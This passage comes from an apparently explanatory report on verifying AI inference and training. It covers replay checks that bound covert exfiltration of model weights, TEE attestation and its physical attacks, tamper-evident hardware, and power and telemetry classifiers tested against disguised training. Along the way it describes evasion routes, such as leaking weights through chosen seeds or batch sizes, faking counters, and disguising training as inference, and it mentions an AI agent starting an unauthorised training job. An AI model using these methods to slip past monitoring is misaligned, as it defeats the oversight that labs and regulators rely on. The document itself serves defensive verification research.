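|---|---|---|---|
| large | 5.00 | 0.20 | 5.20 |
| big | 4.60 | 0.59 | 5.19 |
| huge | 3.10 | −0.40 | 2.70 |

The replay produces "large". If the log contains "big", $\delta$ is 0.01, and a rounding difference could easily explain it. If the log contains "huge", $\delta$ is 2.50, which is hard to explain innocently. Without the seed, all three words would look reasonable.

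The verifier averages $\delta$ over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold, which it sets by running the model honestly on trusted machines and measuring $\delta$. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 2,000 prompts for each configuration. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. They then introduced deliberate faults, including storing the weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, which saves money and makes the model slightly worse. They also tried storing the model's working memory of the conversation, its *KV cache*, in 8 bits.

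The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, show how detection improves with the number of tokens. A value of 1 means the test separates faulty from honest batches perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. The figures apply when the team accepts false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches.

| Tokens per batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
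|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The test missed the small change in temperature, no matter how many tokens it had, when the threshold had to allow for honest runs on different chips. When the verifier used the same type of chip, layout and software as the server, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change.

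Someone has to decide which deviations to treat as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B in a different inference program, with the same weights and full precision, the deviations were about as large as those from the 8-bit KV cache. They left these runs out of the main honest set because a threshold loose enough to include them would also have let the 8-bit cache through. A laboratory can avoid much of this problem by using a single inference program.

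They also describe a variant that compares the model's internal numbers instead of its tokens. The server compresses these numbers into a short fingerprint for each token, and the verifier recomputes it. This variant detects 4-bit weights from as few as two tokens, but it is little help against smuggling, because the fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, not that the model generated it. A corrupted server can write any text, run the correct model over it, and submit a perfect fingerprint.

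### How much could hide in the differences

Rinberg and colleagues use nearly the same score to limit what an attacker could send without raising an alarm. They estimate how likely it is that honest noise would have produced each token with the logged seed, and accept tokens above some threshold. If $|A_t|$ tokens would pass at position $t$, the attacker's choice among them carries at most $\log_2|A_t|$ bits. A whole answer can therefore hide at most

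$$\sum_t \log_2|A_t|$$

bits. At most positions only one token passes, and the attacker can send nothing. In the example above, "large" and "big" would both pass, which gives the attacker one bit.

Because the estimate is imperfect, about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens from the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore add a second criterion, the token's rank in the model's own scores before noise is added. An unlikely token among the top eight is only "suspicious" and can carry at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. An unlikely token ranked lower is "dangerous" and counts as an alarm.

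The tests covered four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the bound was less than 0.5% of the information that an unchecked attacker could send. At 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The false-alarm rate is less clear because the abstract gives it as below 1% of tokens and the list of contributions gives it as 0.01%. The first rate allows up to five false alarms per 500-token answer, and the second means about one in every 20 such answers.

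The bound applies to an attacker that wants to avoid any alarm. One that accepts the risk can fill whole answers with data and hope the team doesn't sample them. But a 500-token answer holds only about a kilobyte, so sending a terabyte would take about a billion answers. Even if the team replayed one answer in a million, it would check about 1,000 of them on average.

Much of this protection comes from the size of the weights, so smaller secrets are less protected. An attacker who accepted a copy compressed from 16 bits per weight to 4 would need about 50 days instead of 200. Rinberg and colleagues point out that someone who has copied an encrypted backup of the weights only needs to smuggle out the key. At 0.5% of 16 bits per token, they could hide a 256-bit key in 3,200 tokens, or about seven long answers, without raising an alarm.

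The limit is tighter if the accomplice cannot learn the seed and the server has little time to search for useful answers. In the experiments, the server had a real choice at only about 2% of positions, usually between two tokens, which works out to roughly 0.02 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues call this a simplified model, because an attacker might find prompts with many more near-ties.

### What the laboratory still has to trust

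The bound depends on several assumptions about the rest of the laboratory:

- The verification server runs the right code.
- The log contains every message that leaves, exactly as it left.
- The attacker can neither predict nor influence which entries the team will check.
- The verification server doesn't itself offer a way to send out the weights.
- The random numbers used to choose tokens come from a source that the attacker cannot influence.

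Rinberg and colleagues also assume that there are no side channels, such as messages encoded in the delays between tokens, and that no answer leaves without a matching prompt. An insider who controls both the inference servers and the verification server could defeat the scheme. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having separate teams run several verification servers on isolated machines. A team that suspects tampering with recent code can use an older version as the reference.

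A corrupted server that can choose its own seeds can use them to leak data. It can generate an answer with each of 1,024 seeds and send the one whose hash begins with the ten bits the attacker wants to leak. The replay will match perfectly, because the model does produce that answer with that seed. The paper is inconsistent on this point, since its threat model lets outside attackers set seeds while its appendix says attackers must have no influence over them. Following the appendix is safer, and it also calls for a limit on retries.

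### Exact replay

Instead of tolerating the noise, the verifier can try to reproduce it. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that inference is rarely random at all. The results differ because the conditions differ, and a verifier that knows the conditions can get the same result down to the last bit. The operator has to record five things:

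1. The chip model.
2. The exact weights, in the number format that the server uses.
3. How the work is divided among chips, separately for reading prompts and writing answers.
4. All software versions and any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at every step.

The first four rarely change while a service is running. The batch size is one whole number per step, which takes almost no space to store. (If a server reads some prompts and writes answers to others in the same step, it also has to log which requests it was reading, which it was answering, and their lengths.) The server must also log the seed and the sampling settings.

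Cankaya ran unmodified inference software on rented Nvidia chips, with models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families. Under fixed conditions, repeated runs almost always gave identical results. Results also matched across different chips of the same type, and between the H100 and H200, which share a design. The exceptions came from kernels in which parallel threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish. Such kernels affected Kimi-K2-Thinking and, with one setting switched off, a compressed version of Qwen3-8B.

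Cankaya wrote an emulator that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors, so the verifier doesn't need the same chips. For one block of Qwen3-4B on an A100 chip, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers he compared. It did equally well on another type of block on four kinds of chip, as long as the chips used an open library of kernels. Nvidia's own library was harder to match because its choice of kernel follows no obvious pattern, so he had to catalogue the choices. The one remaining mismatch was on the H100 with short inputs, where 37.9% of the numbers in one operation differed. Qwen3-4B is also small and has a simpler structure than most leading models. Cankaya expects the method to extend to those models, but he has not built that version.

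Exact replay also makes the records smaller, because the server can store just a hash of a single set of numbers from the end of the computation. The verifier then checks whether its replay gives the same hash. This wouldn't work with approximate replay, because two almost equal numbers have completely different hashes.

The operator's servers don't slow down, whereas an earlier method that forced the same results at every batch size reduced their output by about 20%. Cankaya estimates that the verifier would need about three server processors to do the arithmetic for replaying 3,200 requests a day with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. He gives 275 for ten times as many requests, each much longer, but this seems to leave out the 60% utilisation he assumes for the smaller figure. Including it gives about 460. Emulation would multiply both figures by at least ten, so the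 range runs from about 30 processors to several thousand. That is more than the "tens to hundreds" he mentions elsewhere, but still small for a company with a large data centre.

### How much mismatch to tolerate

The right tolerance depends on what the verifier suspects. Approximate matching is enough to catch accidental faults, which aren't designed to evade detection. A server that uses 4-bit weights by mistake uses them for every answer, so the team can average over more tokens until the difference stands out from the noise. Approximate matching is also enough to catch most substitutions of a cheaper model, since these save money only if they affect many answers.

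An attacker that chooses its deviations can keep each one within the tolerance, so Rinberg and colleagues measure the tolerance in bits. They accept that some information will get through, because a thief who needs 200 days to steal a model may be discovered in the meantime or end up with an outdated one. Cankaya is concerned with covert adversaries and wants to remove the tolerance, because any that remains lets them cheat without being caught.

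Another of his reasons, which a limit on hidden messages does not address, is that an operator might do undeclared work alongside the declared work. Suppose it reports batches of 64 requests but processes 65, leaving the extra one out of the log. The other 64 answers barely change, so an approximate check passes them. When Cankaya replayed work on a different generation of chip, he could not tell a change of batch size from the effect of changing chips, although a different weight format stood out by a factor of more than 20. The fast prefill replay also missed changes in batch size, even on the same type of chip. To check the batch size, the verifier therefore has to replay the generation token by token, losing the speed advantage of prefill.

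Even exact replay can miss an extra request. Some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size did not affect how the model processed the prompt. The content of the other requests in a batch never affected the result. An operator could therefore replace a declared request with a secret one of the same length, and only replaying that declared request would reveal the swap. If the operator uses kernels that give the same result at every batch size, as DeepSeek does for its V4 model, the outputs contain no trace of the batch size. Cankaya suggests that a verifier could forbid such kernels.

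A laboratory worried about theft might instead want kernels whose results don't depend on the batch size. Otherwise, an attacker who controls a server could choose the batch size that tips a near-tie towards the token they want, report that batch size truthfully, and still pass exact replay.

Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical tests to remain necessary where many kinds of chips and software are in use. A single laboratory has more control over its equipment, so exact replay looks feasible there. But exact replay conflicts somewhat with the advice to keep the verification server simple and separate, because the server must reproduce every rounding step of the software it checks. An emulator on ordinary processors could ease this conflict once it covers the models that laboratories serve.

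### Access to weights, prompts and code

Every replay needs the weights, prompts and code, and usually the seeds. A company's own security team can get all of these without showing anything to an outsider. Customers may still object to staff reading their conversations. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting each user's suspicious tokens under a pseudonym that changes regularly, and looking more closely only at users with high counts.

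Outsiders can use these methods today if the weights are public. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that offer Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness and the need for a seed. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertises. The other three companies' answers deviated more, but two of them used an older conversation template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest company could evade this test by running the proper model only for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all other requests.

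When a model's weights are secret, a customer or regulator can run the replay only if the laboratory gives them access to the weights, which the laboratory's own checks are meant to protect.

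## Chips that certify the software they run

Many server processors and some AI chips support *attestation*, which can partially substitute for replay when a regulator has no access to the weights. The chip signs a statement of which software it started, and anyone with the chip maker's public key can check the signature remotely. If the regulator knows that the servers started an approved program that logs every request, it has a reason to believe the log.

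The prover is semi-trusted here in a narrow sense. The verifier relies on the chip's manufacturer and on the operator not to tamper with the hardware, but it doesn't rely on the operator's software or administrators.

### From a factory key to a signed report

Suppose the operator of the 20,000-chip data centre wants to show a regulator that its servers run an approved program for answering users. It runs the program in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the administrators' own software. Vendors sell TEEs with attestation under the name *confidential computing*. The process has five steps:

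1. During manufacture, the maker puts a secret key into each chip, where software cannot read it. The chip uses this key to certify the keys that sign its reports, and the maker's own certificate links them to a genuine chip.
2. The program starts inside a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system. As each piece of software loads, the system hashes it and mixes the hash into a register: $r_{\text{new}}=H(r_{\text{old}}, H(\text{next piece}))$, where $H$ is the hash function. Software can extend the register but cannot reset it, so one changed byte in an early piece changes the final value for good.
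3. The processor encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. The operator's software still hands out memory and devices, but it sees only scrambled data and the pattern of access.
4. On request, the chip signs a report with the register values, the firmware version and an identifier unique to that chip. The report also includes a random number from the verifier, so the operator cannot reuse an old one. Intel's version has a 64-byte field that the program can fill itself, for example with a hash of the weights.
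5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates, rejects firmware with known flaws, and compares the register values with those of the approved software. Only then does it (or a customer) open an encrypted connection to the program.

Large models run mostly on AI chips, which are separate from the ordinary processor. Nvidia's H100 has its own key and report. The virtual machine, which runs on the processor, collects this report and exchanges data with the AI chip over an encrypted link, so trust in the AI chip depends partly on the processor.

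Attestation records which software started but doesn't block any of it. A related feature, *secure boot*, makes the chip refuse to run system software that lacks an approved signature. The chip maker usually approves the software, though Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer that authority to a verifier.

### What a verifier learns from the report

The regulator receives hashes, version numbers and signatures, but not the weights or the prompts. It learns that the approved program started on a genuine chip and, if the program reports a hash of the weights, which model it loaded. A trusted execution environment can also run a regulator's secret test questions on a laboratory's secret weights and release only the score. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted such evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

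Businesses have their own reasons to use this technology. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) discusses private AI services from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil that use attestation to show customers that the company cannot read their data. A regulator could make nearly the same check as a customer's app. The paper came from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and does not necessarily represent the institute's view.

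A hash only identifies a program. Someone still has to read the source code, decide whether it obeys the rules, and confirm that compiling it produces the program with that hash. Many programs don't compile to exactly the same file every time, and laboratories may not want outsiders to read their inference code.

The measurement also has to cover every setting that matters. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's design in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed that incomplete measurements are a source of vulnerabilities. If the hash covers the program but not the setting that turns logging on, the operator can turn logging off and still get a report that shows nothing wrong.

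Even a complete measurement describes only how the virtual machine started. In *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who exploits a bug after startup and swaps the weights or sends the request to another model. Their system passes the program's memory writes, except those to local variables, through a small monitor that records whether anything but the requested model wrote to the output. The result goes into the signed report. Requests took 1.07 times as long on average with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with simple neural networks. These models are tiny, so the slowdown for a large language model is still unknown.

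The biggest gap is work that no report covers. While one virtual machine produces valid reports, the operator can start a second one on the same hardware with a different model and no logging. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations per second, that diverts 1% of its capacity. To reach $10^{24}$ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, it would need

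$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.01\times 10^{4}\times 10^{15}}=10^{7}\text{ seconds},$$

or about 116 days. This assumes that the chips run at full rated speed. At 40% utilisation it would take about 290 days.

Baker and colleagues outline a remedy based on permanent secure boot. If a chip can start only with system software that certifies each workload, the operator cannot simply leave a certificate out. The verifier would also need a register of every chip to notice when one stops reporting. Neither measure helps with chips that are missing from the register.

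Activity counters inside the chip might show whether the reported work matches what the chip did, but they conflict with confidentiality. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) explains that AI chips that support TEEs turn off such measurements during a confidential computation because an attacker could use them to get around the isolation.

### The maker, the firmware and the building

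Anyone who controls the maker's certifying keys can produce a valid report for any program without owning a chip. Gloria Z calls this the hardest part of TEEs to accept, since a few companies such as AMD, Intel and Nvidia generate the keys. An American regulator checking an American company may be comfortable with that. If China were checking the same company, it could rely on the reports only to the extent that the chip makers could refuse a US government request to forge them.

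The chips also run firmware, low-level software that has flaws like any other. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Manufacturers can often fix these remotely. Intel, for instance, issued an update for a flaw in how some Xeon 6 processors handled protected memory. A verifier that ignores version numbers would still accept reports from machines without the update.

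Physical custody is harder to deal with. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency, distinguishes four kinds of attacker. In compute verification they correspond to quite different provers:

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Example in compute verification | Do chip makers claim protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Programs on the same machine | Another customer of the cloud provider | Yes |
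| Administrator | The machine's operating system | A hacker or dishonest employee working remotely | Yes |
| Person at the machine | Memory chips and wiring | An operator that owns the building | No |
| Maker or supplier | Secret keys in the hardware | A state that can put pressure on the maker | No |

Engineers developed TEEs mainly to protect against the administrator. *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from the American research organisation MITRE, lists among its adversaries a malicious insider at the cloud company and an attacker with privileged access to its infrastructure. Someone who attacks only through software has to get past the isolation built into the chip, but an operator that owns the building can also take a server apart with nobody there to object.

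Three attacks published in 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, show that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the protection of Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments (TEEs). According to SecurityWeek, the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips can also be defeated. If someone has had such access, a verifier can no longer trust that the machine's data is secret or that its reports are accurate.

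Neither AMD nor Intel promised a full fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company planned no mitigations because physical attacks were out of scope. AMD had given the same answer to another report in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel also called WireTap and Battering RAM out of scope, but pointed to an extra integrity check on its newer Xeon processors that gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. TEE.fail also affects processors with this check, and Intel did not change its position in *TEE.fail* (2025).

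In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects this defence, arguing that physical access is exactly the threat that TEEs should meet. The makers' technical documents did exclude that threat. However, ANSSI observes that commercial providers often present confidential computing as equivalent to running a program on one's own premises, which would include resistance to physical attack. RAND's advice for protecting the most dangerous models, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, also calls for TEEs that resist physical attacks. Whatever customers were entitled to expect, a verifier cannot count on a protection that the makers say they don't offer.

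### Proving where a server stands

One response to the attacks is to prove that a server is in a building where nobody would carry them out. An ordinary report can't prove this. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, points out that the report looks the same whether the server is in a large cloud data centre or a garage.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds a second signature. Servers usually contain a separate security chip that also records the software loaded at start-up. In this scheme, the data-centre company issues the certificate for the second chip, and the verifier accepts the processor's report only if the two records match. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel processors. According to Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, Intel has announced a feature called Platform Ownership Endorsement that also addresses physical attacks.

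The design assumes that the data-centre company is a disinterested third party that would lose more in reputation than it could gain by tampering. That is reasonable if a start-up rents servers from Google and wants to convince its customers, but if Google is the prover, the assumption is circular because it requires trusting the company being checked.

### Whether the chips can earn more trust

Baker and colleagues think verification by the chip itself could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because the chip has direct access to the code and data, while meters and cables give only indirect evidence of what it computes. But they consider the security features of current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken those of leading companies.

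They also argue that some of the difficulty is inherent, because the same chip has to do the AI work and certify it. Better security may therefore slow the chip or delay its release. A flaw in finished hardware usually cannot be repaired, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Without a major effort, they expect flaws that let provers bypass on-chip checks. For these reasons they also look at separate monitoring devices, which can be designed with security as the priority.

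Gloria Z agrees that today's TEEs are too vulnerable for use in a treaty but is more hopeful that they can be fixed. In this view, years of testing can resolve bugs and side channels, and open chip designs such as OpenTitan suggest that hardware can become easier to audit. There is no settled solution for how to limit unreported computation or how to handle the need to trust a few vendors to generate the keys.

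Companies that sell private AI services need readable code and complete measurements, so the market may well pay for those repairs. It is less likely to pay for chips that withstand attacks by their own owners. Gloria Z concedes that companies gain little from robustness against extreme adversaries, and a hardware security expert similarly told Baker and colleagues that it is very difficult to convince hardware companies to give up performance for security.

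Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes to protect the building as well as the chips. Individual processors, AI chips and network chips can already attest to their own state. Aarne would extend this attestation to the whole data centre and add tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can view, along with access controls they can verify. An operator could then prove to a regulator at any moment that it meets security requirements. The proposal comes from a short conference talk and is not a tested design. Aarne says it still needs research and precise standards, without which governments can neither mandate verifiability nor make agreements about it.

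The cameras would help address physical attacks, which chip makers leave out of their threat models. ANSSI similarly advises users who fear a targeted attack by their cloud provider to choose a provider they trust or physically protect their own hardware. A verifier can't do either, so it needs guards or cameras that the operator doesn't control.

### FlexHEG

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, would put protection around each AI chip. In Petrie and Aarne's design, which a British research agency commissioned, a *guarantee processor* monitors the chip and checks its work against agreed rules. A *secure enclosure* protects the processor and the chip from tampering.

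The verifier fears that the prover will bypass such a device, while the prover fears that the device contains a back door for spying on its work or disabling its chips. Petrie and Aarne would make the design open so that both sides can audit it. The rules could change only if enough parties named in advance approved the update. The checks would run automatically inside the enclosure, so auditors would learn whether the work complied without receiving details of the model.

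The AI chip itself could remain proprietary. In the more robust version, the guarantee processor sits directly in the path of data entering and leaving the chip, for instance replacing the part that connects the chip to the network. Verification then doesn't require trusting what happens inside the chip. One worked example uses such processors to count the operations in a training run spread over many chips.

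For checking past work, an enclosure that shows a mark when opened is enough against a covert adversary, which won't open it if it expects an inspector to find the mark. A prover that no longer minds exposure could break the enclosure open and keep using the chip. If the agreement also restricts future use, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip before an attacker can bypass those restrictions.

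Little of this existed when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025. They mention a prototype that measures power, and list the tamper-evident enclosure, the trustworthy guarantee processor and the automated checks as future projects. They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies were planning. Retrofitting existing chips might be fast enough, but an attacker could more easily separate the added part from the chip.

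Building this certification into new chips would take 1 to 4 years of design and manufacturing. It would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI. If a maker had started in October 2026, the changeover would end between mid-2030 and late 2034.

Publishing a chip's design does not prove that the factory followed it. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning finished devices and taking a random sample apart, but they list comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an unsolved research problem. A small guarantee processor should be easier to compare than a whole AI chip, which is a good reason to keep it simple.

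### Which provers attestation suits

Attestation works well for a laboratory protecting itself from hackers and dishonest administrators. It could confirm that the server replaying a sample of the laboratory's answers runs the right code, which the scheme against stolen weights has to assume. It also suits a developer that rents chips from a cloud company, if the regulator trusts both the cloud company and the chip maker. In both cases, someone other than the suspect controls access to the machines.

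A domestic company that owns its data centre is a borderline case. To forge reports from many chips, it would have to tamper with many machines, and technicians would know. Reports alone would not be enough to deter it, because it would have plenty of time to tamper, but adding seals and occasional inspections might be enough if the company fears exposure.

If the prover is fully adversarial, the verifier needs independent control over physical access to the chips before it can rely much on their reports. This requires a register of every chip, seals or enclosures that show tampering, cameras whose recordings the operator cannot alter, and the right to inspect any machines the verifier chooses, which is difficult to negotiate between rival states. Each report carries one chip's identifier, so the operator has to compromise every chip whose reports it wants to forge.

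In the 20,000-chip data centre, 200 compromised chips could reach $10^{24}$ operations in about 58 days at full rated speed. A random sample of 300 chips would include at least one compromised chip with about 95% probability. With only 20 compromised chips, the operator would need about 580 days, and inspectors would have to examine about 2,800 chips for the same probability. Both sample sizes assume that tampering always leaves a mark that inspectors recognise.

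No number of these inspections would help if the chip maker had given its keys to the prover's government, because the operator could forge the reports of all 20,000 chips without breaking a seal. States that cannot agree on a chip maker to trust therefore need a different approach, such as monitoring the cables with simpler devices that each side builds for itself.

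## Power and telemetry readings from machines the operator controls

Every operation on a chip uses energy, so a meter on the supply cable gives some indication of how much computing the chips are doing. The meter reveals no weights, prompts or code, and a state could build one without relying on any chip maker. The chips also have built-in counters for power, temperature and memory use, which ordinary monitoring software can read remotely. A regulator could use either source to work out whether the chips are training a model and how much computing they are doing in total. But an operator can falsify what its own software reports. Readings from a meter that belongs to the verifier are harder to falsify, though someone has to enter the building to install it.

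### Why training looks different from inference

Inference only runs data forward through the model. Each training step adds a backward pass, which calculates corrections to the weights, and an update, which applies them. The update mostly moves numbers to and from memory, so the arithmetic circuits do little work and the chip's power briefly dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this update sets training apart more than any other feature.

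The phases of training repeat with every step, so power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. The swings are larger when thousands of chips train one model together, because they all calculate at the same time and then exchange results, which takes less power than calculating. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that this cycle repeats about once a second. The load on a service that answers users is less regular because it depends on when requests arrive. Memory use is another clue, since it tends to climb when training starts and then level off.

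Average readings alone are not enough to separate training from inference. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried 286 deliberately difficult inference settings on one type of chip. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training. Their method therefore relies on how the readings change over time.

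Training takes three times as much computation as inference for the same number of tokens, so some argue that energy puts a hard limit on disguising training as inference. But the extra energy exposes training only if the verifier knows how many tokens the chips processed. Otherwise, an operator can explain the same electricity bill by claiming three times as many users.

Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it has written itself, already involves a lot of inference between updates.

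### Five rounds of disguises

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a chip's own counters reveal training. They read nine counters once a second, including power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and how busy the chip was. Reading them doesn't noticeably slow the chip. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200, with up to eight chips working together. Of these, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, a random forest that combines the votes of 400 decision trees, used half a minute of readings at a time.

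The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. The paper presents this as the result for undisguised work, but the figure covers 1,396 runs, so it must include most of the 421 runs in which training was disguised. Average accuracy was 97.6% for undisguised work of a type missing from the classifier's training data, and 100% for new runs of types it had been trained on. The classifier also worked on chip models it had not been trained on, with at least 99.4% accuracy when it had data from the other eight.

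False alarms are a bigger problem than these figures suggest. The classifier mistook 3.06% of non-training work for training. If the 20,000-chip data centre ran only inference, it would produce 57.6 million half-minute readings a day, about 1.8 million of them false alarms. A verifier could remove scattered errors by raising the threshold or waiting for an alarm to persist, but a legitimate service that looks like training will set off alarms for as long as it runs.

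Rahman and Tajdari then alternated between improving the disguises and improving the classifier. The table's third column gives detection rates before they trained the classifier on the new round. For the last column, they retrained the classifier on every disguise except the one being tested.

| Round | Kind of disguise | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
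| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other programs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combining methods on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading the work over several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The classifier always detected disguises it had trained on. When retrained on 19 of the 20 families of disguise, it detected the remaining family 92.2% of the time on average. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has a structural advantage, especially when several chips work together.

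That average applies to a cheater who picks a disguise at random. A real cheater would try many in private and use the best, and the verifier could not train on a disguise it had never encountered. The low end of each range therefore matters more than the average. The hardest case, at 42.6%, mixed inference with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a form of training that changes only a small set of added weights. LoRA is useful for adapting a finished model but a poor substitute for training a large model from scratch.

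Rahman and Tajdari call the fifth round a disaster scenario, in which a developer has stolen the regulator's classifier. Between states, such access to the classifier could be routine, since a government may refuse to have its data centres monitored by software it hasn't inspected. None of the disguises for several chips used knowledge of the classifier, so the excellent results in that row don't show how well it would detect disguises that did. The experiments also left out clusters of more than eight chips and services that answer many users at once, which are the main work of an inference data centre.

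### Who can falsify the counters

A company that rents chips from a cloud provider controls its own programs but not the operating system, so the provider can read genuine counters. The provider could use them to detect a company that trained for 90 days but claimed to have spent 62 of those days answering users, without reading any of the company's data. The company may be adversarial, as long as the regulator trusts the provider to pass on the readings.

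An operator that owns the hardware can make the monitoring software return invented numbers, or play back a recording of a permitted job while a forbidden one runs. No improvement to the classifier helps with that. Rahman and Tajdari say three protections would be needed:

- Software must read the counters through a path that the operator cannot alter.
- A key in the hardware must sign the readings, with a safeguard against reusing old ones.
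- Secure boot must ensure that the approved classifier is running.

According to Kimpson and colleagues, the tamper-resistant path and certified monitoring software do not exist yet. Relying on them would also require trusting the chip maker again.

Without these protections, the counters are useful evidence only if the verifier trusts the owner not to alter the readings. An honest company could use its own counters to detect a training job started by one of its AI agents, provided the agent had no control over the monitoring software. A hostile state could falsify the readings from its data centre, so they give a verifier no more evidence than the state's own statements.

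*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signals that might survive such tampering. It measures how long computations and memory accesses take on the chip, which can change when other work competes for it. These timings are harder to fake than a simple counter reading, but Kimpson and colleagues point out that the tests still run on the operator's untrusted hardware.

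A power meter outside the machine can detect activity that the chip's own counters miss. For 49 workloads on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari also logged the power at the wall with a household smart plug. For ordinary AI and scientific work, the wall reading was 68–80 watts higher than the chip's own figure. For four of the disguises, the gap was 180–230 watts because they kept the computer's main processor busy, and the plug measured that processor's power while the AI chip's counters did not.

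### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. The probe measured changes in the current 10 million times a second, and the chip's owner could not change the readings without changing the work. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, using 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted these into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even though it had not been trained on recordings of the models used in the test.

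The probe could be much slower and cheaper, because nearly all of the useful signal lay below 20 kHz and accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many measurements.

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings with four disguises. A classifier trained only on undisguised work detected 94–100% of genuine training. It detected every case of one disguise, 74–92% of another, 80–100% of a third and only 30–74% of LoRA mixed with inference. When tested on each disguise after training on the other three, it detected at least 99% of cases, except for the LoRA mixture, where the rate rose to 48–88%. The ranges reflect uncertainty across the 17 models.

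An extra rule that searches for the power dip during an update raised this to 98–100%. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule after studying that disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would do against a different one.

All four disguises reduced training speed, by 28% to 69% for the four models whose speeds the paper lists. At those reduced speeds, a 90-day training run would take 125 to 293 days, which gives other methods more time to detect it. Those models ran on a single chip, so the slowdown on a large cluster could be different.

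The experiment also covered a narrower range of workloads than a real data centre runs. The inference recordings captured only prompt processing, not the word-by-word generation of answers. Every training recording included at least one complete update, but a longer training step might not fit into a five-second recording.

The probe gives reasonably good evidence when the operator is a semi-trusted company that may lie about its work but doesn't tamper with the meter, because such a company would probably disguise its work with a known method or not at all. When the operator is a state that can develop its own disguises, the probe is better at making cheating harder than at proving that no training took place.

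### How much hidden work fits under a power reading

A verifier might also want to know how many operations ran, whatever their purpose. Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power as

$$P = P_0 + rF,$$

where $P_0$ is the overhead, $r$ is the energy per operation and $F$ is the number of operations per second. If $P_0$ and $r$ were fixed, the verifier could simply solve for $F$. The operator can change both.

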